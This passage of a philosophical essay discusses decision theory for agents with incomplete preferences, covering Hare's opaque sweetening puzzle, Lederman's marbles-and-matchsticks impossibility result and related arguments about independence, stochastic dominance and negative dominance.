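The standard example comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). An agent has no preference between two prizes, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't give her a preference. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, and then adds a dollar to the right box. She knows all this but can't see inside the boxes, and she may keep only one. Hare asks whether she must take the one with the dollar.

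Suppose two utility functions are compatible with her preferences, and the dollar adds 0.1 on both.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and a dollar | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B and a dollar | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Expected utility of the right box | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of the left box | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right box is better on both functions, whatever their scale, because the dollar is always an improvement. But if she could see that the right box contained A, she would be comparing A and a dollar with B. The right box would then be better by 1.1 on function 1 and worse by 0.9 on function 2, so she would have no preference. If she saw that it contained B, it would be worse by 0.9 on function 1 and better by 1.1 on function 2, and she would still have no preference.

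Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, set out Hare's arguments on both sides. One argument for taking the dollar relies on a simpler case, in which a single box contains A or B, depending on a coin toss, and the agent can take it with or without a dollar:

1. In the one-box case she must take the dollar, because she is better off with it whichever prize the box contains.
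2. In both cases she is choosing between an even chance of A or B and an even chance of the same prizes with a dollar added.
3. Which options are permissible depends only on the outcomes they might produce and the probabilities of those outcomes.
4. So she must take the right box.

The argument for permitting either box starts from what she would think if she knew more:

1. If she could see inside both boxes, she would have no preference between their contents and could rationally take either.
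2. She knows this already, although she doesn't know which prize is where.
3. If she knows that she could rationally take a box after learning all the facts, she can rationally take it now.
4. So she may take either box.

Hare developed a decision theory for each conclusion and leans towards prospectism, which requires her to take the dollar. Prospectism is in effect Levi's E-admissibility, so it permits any option that is best on at least one compatible function. The rival theory, deferentialism, lets her use a different utility function for each way the coin might have fallen, such as function 1 if the left box contains A and function 2 if it contains B. The left box then scores 1 in both cases and the right box only 0.1, so she may take the left.

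### What the utility functions take for granted

Anyone who represents an agent's preferences by a set of utility functions, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, has to accept the third premise of the argument for the dollar. The theorem describes each option only as a list of outcomes and their probabilities, so it can't record which prize would have been in the other box. The independence axiom then favours the right box in two steps:

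1. She prefers A and a dollar to A. So she prefers an even chance of A and a dollar or B to an even chance of A or B.
2. She prefers B and a dollar to B. So adding a dollar to B in the improved gamble improves it again, and the result is the right box.

So the full-information argument must fail at its third premise. She can be required to take the right box before looking, even if she knows that she'd be free to take either box after looking.

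Giving up independence wouldn't be enough to permit choosing the left box, because stochastic dominance also favours the right. We can pair the right box's 50% chance of A plus a dollar with the left box's 50% chance of A, and do the same for B. The right box has the better prize in each pair. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader argues that we should compare lotteries this way even when we can't rank some of their outcomes. Many theories that reject independence, including those that allow for extra caution about risk, still accept stochastic dominance.

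### The case for leaving the dollar behind

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an option if, whatever happens, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes pass. In the one-box case, leaving the dollar fails because the agent ends up with the same prize and a dollar less. Bales and colleagues therefore reject the premise that only outcomes and probabilities matter.

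Bales and colleagues also point out that prospectism treats the two cases alike only when the odds are close to even. Suppose the right box contains A if a die lands on six and B otherwise. The right box is then better than the left on function 2, by 0.93 to 0.17, but worse on function 1, by 0.27 to 0.83, so prospectism permits either. With these functions, prospectism requires her to take the dollar only if the chance that the right box contains A is between 45% and 55%. In the one-box case, she must take the dollar whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues see this as a mismatch between the theory and the intuition behind it. A prospectist can reply that once the odds are uneven, the boxes offer different chances of A and B, so it is no surprise that she can't rank them.

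Hare also argues that the agent should take the right box because she has a reason to take it (the dollar) and no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with the case of a woman who has lost her clothes in a fire. A charity flips a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual shop, then adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box, and the charity also adds a suit to each box. She would far rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything else she might get, and only the left box can give her both. She should therefore take the left box, even though both boxes give her the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box contains a dollar. So we can't decide by comparing the contents one item at a time. This defeats the argument from reasons,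 but not the argument from the one-box case, which compares whole outcomes.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues from the purpose of decision theory that we may sometimes reject an option that every value function favours. In her example, a donor must deliver cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, which are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but he has forgotten which is which. If he drives east, he can also give a lift to a traveller. Every value function favours driving east, but Schoenfield thinks he may drive west. Her principle, LINK, is that if you are certain neither of two options will turn out better than the other, you aren't required to take either. She says a theory that requires him to drive east has an "expected-value fetish", because we want good outcomes and expected value matters only as a guide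 to them.

Defenders of taking the dollar need not appeal to expected value, however, since stochastic dominance also favours taking it. LINK also applies only if the agent is certain that neither box is better for her. If she has a precise utility function that she doesn't know, one of the boxes is better for her and she can't tell which, so taking the dollar is ordinary expected utility maximisation. If her preferences are vague, one box is still better on every way of making them precise. Schoenfield replies that it would be odd for the donor to be definitely required to drive east when neither outcome is definitely better. But the requirement has a basis if it is definite that one of them is better, even though it is unsettled which. The case for leaving the dollar is strongest for someone who has no preference between A and B, not even a vague or hidden one.

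### Mira's marbles and matchsticks

The boxes are puzzling because of how the coin pairs the prizes. She prefers A plus a dollar to A alone, but she never has to choose between them. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents a puzzle that doesn't depend on how the prizes are paired.

Mira collects marbles and matchsticks and always wants more of each. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or even five. She also has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. For small amounts, each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the one before, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake.

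Lederman offers her the Hard Game, a coin toss in which heads means four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles, and tails means four more marbles and two fewer matchsticks. He considers three constraints on her preferences:

- Unidimensional Expectations: if a gamble's prizes differ only in matchsticks or only in marbles, she is indifferent between the gamble and its average prize.
- Independence, as before.
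- Negative Dominance: if she prefers one gamble to another, she prefers at least one of its prizes to at least one of the other's.

These constraints conflict. Write (x, y) for a gain of x matchsticks and y marbles, so that (0, 0) is keeping what she has.

1. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) averages (0, 0), so Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The same is true of a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
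2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die with those four prizes.
3. Improve the die roll by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved roll to what she has.
4. Two of the improved prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), contain the same number of marbles and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), contain the same number of matchsticks and average (4, −2).
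5. By Unidimensional Expectations and Independence, replacing each pair with its average leaves her exactly as well off. This turns the improved roll into an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.

So Mira must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, although she doesn't prefer either of its prizes. That violates Negative Dominance.

A set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a marble is worth m matchsticks to Mira, where m can be anything from 1/3 to 3. The prize (4, −2) is worth 4 − 2m, which is negative if m is above 2. The prize (−2, 4) is worth 4m − 2, which is negative if m is below 1/2. She can't rank either prize against what she has, but their average value is 1 + m, which is always positive.

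Someone who takes the dollar in Hare's puzzle can still accept Negative Dominance, because A and a dollar is better than A. Someone who accepts Competitiveness already has an answer for Mira, which is that she may keep what she has. But Lederman shows that Competitiveness, which is in effect Hare's principle of Recognition, conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations even without Independence. Consider these two gambles:

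| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks only | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Marbles only | (0, −2) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

To Mira, the marbles gamble is as good as getting a free marble and the other gamble is as good as getting nothing, so she must prefer the marbles gamble. But Competitiveness permits her to choose either gamble, because she can't rank the two prizes they give if the coin lands heads, or the two they give if it lands tails.

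Deferentialism, which agrees with Competitiveness about the boxes, has the further problem that it lets Mira decline a bet that favours her and involves no trade-off between marbles and matchsticks. Suppose a coin toss would gain her two matchsticks or lose her one. Deferentialism lets her value the win with a function on which matchsticks matter little and the loss with one on which they matter a lot. On a scale where one marble and one matchstick are together worth 1, a matchstick is worth between 0.25 and 0.75, so she can count the win as 0.5 and the loss as 0.75 and refuse the bet.

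### The ways out and what they cost

One response is to keep Independence and give up Negative Dominance, which preserves the whole framework of compatible utility functions. But Lederman finds the resulting preferences bizarre. When Mira is offered a choice between what she has and the two trades, she doesn't know what to pick. If she is instead offered a choice between what she has and a coin toss between the trades, she must take the toss, even though she doesn't enjoy coin tosses.

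A variation on another of his examples is even harder to accept. Suppose a gamble gives her a 60% chance of nothing, a 20% chance of (9, −3) and a 20% chance of (−3, 9). It averages (1.2, 1.2), so she must prefer it to a sure (1, 1). Yet she will probably get nothing, which is definitely worse than (1, 1), and she doesn't prefer either of the other prizes to (1, 1). Lederman reports that Ryan Doody had already used cases that depend on pairing, like Hare's, to argue that believers in incomplete preferences must sometimes choose a gamble that is never better and probably worse. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops this argument into a separate impossibility result.

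One defence of the toss is that if Mira could play the Hard Game 100 times, borrowing when she ran out, she would have a 99.9% chance of ending up with more marbles and more matchsticks. That is a good reason to adopt a policy of playing, but not obviously a reason to play once. Another defence is that on every compatible function, at least one of the two trades is better than what she has. E-admissibility therefore rules out keeping what she has in the three-way choice, just as it excluded treatment H. This makes her preference for the toss look less strange. Lederman discusses a rule of this kind, also from Levi, and finds it implausible because she would be allowed to keep what she has if only one of the trades were on offer.

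Vagueness offers a fuller explanation. If it is merely indeterminate which trade is better for Mira, the toss can be definitely better than what she has even though neither trade is definitely better. But people who think some outcomes really are neither better nor worse than others can't use this explanation.

Another option is to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent. Under this theory, a gamble is as good as its average whenever Mira can rank all its prizes against each other. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is therefore as good as (1, 1), but the Hard Game isn't. The theory also includes stochastic dominance, so it requires taking the dollar in Hare's puzzle.

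Its drawback is that, to block the five-step argument, it has to deny either that the die roll is as good as what Mira has or that the improved roll is as good as the Hard Game. Lederman can't explain why either claim should be false. The usual objection to independence is that it rules out reasonable caution, but that doesn't apply here because Mira isn't cautious.

This theory and the set of utility functions can give the same results for every riskless trade Mira could make. They give different results for the Hard Game, so we can't work out whether she should play from her preferences over riskless trades alone. Anyone who models her without a precise exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks still needs a rule for risk, and has to defend it separately.

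Giving up Unidimensional Expectations seems hopeless, because being indifferent between such gambles and their averages is more or less what it means to value marbles evenly and be neutral about risk. Lederman also proves versions of the conflict from much weaker assumptions.

Requiring complete preferences, with a single exchange rate, allows all three constraints to hold together. Lederman counts this as some, but not strong, evidence for completeness. He argues that someone who knows that neither of two lives is better than the other has no reason to form a preference between them, and that awkward results about gambles don't show that one of the lives must be better. Similarly, he argues, even if it is hard to say what a casino bet is worth, that casts no doubt on how we value a bundle of dollar bills.

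I think he is right that the puzzle can't settle the matter alone, but it makes incomplete preferences less attractive, because part of their appeal was that an agent could drop completeness and keep everything else.

### Sharing the risk between two people

The same conflict arises when the gamble is over other people's lives. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine two people who could each become an artist or a banker, where neither life is better than the other and a small improvement to the artist's life doesn't change that. In the split lottery, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, with a coin flip determining which. In the matched lottery, both become artists with the small improvement if the coin lands heads, and bankers if it lands tails.

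Suppose the two lives have the utilities of A and B in Hare's puzzle, the improvement adds 0.1, and we sum the two people's utilities.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split lottery, heads or tails | 1 | 1 |
| Matched lottery, heads | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Matched lottery, tails | 0 | 2 |
| Matched lottery, expected total | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Neither result of the matched lottery is better than either result of the split lottery, so by Negative Dominance the matched lottery isn't better. But both lotteries give each person an even chance of the two careers, and only the matched lottery improves one of those careers. The matched lottery therefore gives each person a better prospect, which seems to make it better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgement Personal Good.

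Tarsney and colleagues use the conflict to argue that value is complete, but they allow that one could reject either principle instead. Some egalitarians reject Personal Good because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out. That objection is weak here, since the matched lottery always gives both people the same kind of life. Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incomparability would do better to reject Negative Dominance, a move that would also rule out deferentialism. They add that the two principles can conflict even when value is complete, if there is no limit on how many people might exist, so at least one of them probably has exceptions anyway.

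This gives a reason to accept some gambles whose prizes one doesn't prefer. The reason doesn't apply to Mira, because it depends on two people each having an interest in a better prospect, and marbles and matchsticks have no interests to respect.

### Why the patient escapes, and when she wouldn't

The patient can rank no relief, partial relief and cure, so the gaps in her preferences are only between treatments. She can't rank treatment S against treatment G. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds S and which holds G, and one box also waives a small fee. If she knew all the facts, she would know whether G was going to cure her, and would then prefer one treatment to the other. The full-information argument therefore fails at its first premise, that she would still have no preference if she knew all the facts, and she should take the box with the waiver.

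Her utility functions also cannot conflict with Negative Dominance. If no outcome of one treatment is better than any outcome of another, every compatible function ranks the first treatment no higher than the second.

Her position would be more like Mira's if she couldn't rank the outcomes themselves. Suppose her current drug leaves her in some pain and slightly drowsy. A new drug is equally likely to leave her in much less pain but drowsier, or more alert but in more pain, and she can't rank either result against her present state. If the doctor uses a set of utility functions, the new drug may be better on all of them. If the doctor uses Lederman's alternative theory, the two drugs remain unranked. Asking her to compare results she would get for certain won't settle which theory to use, but asking whether she would take the gamble might.
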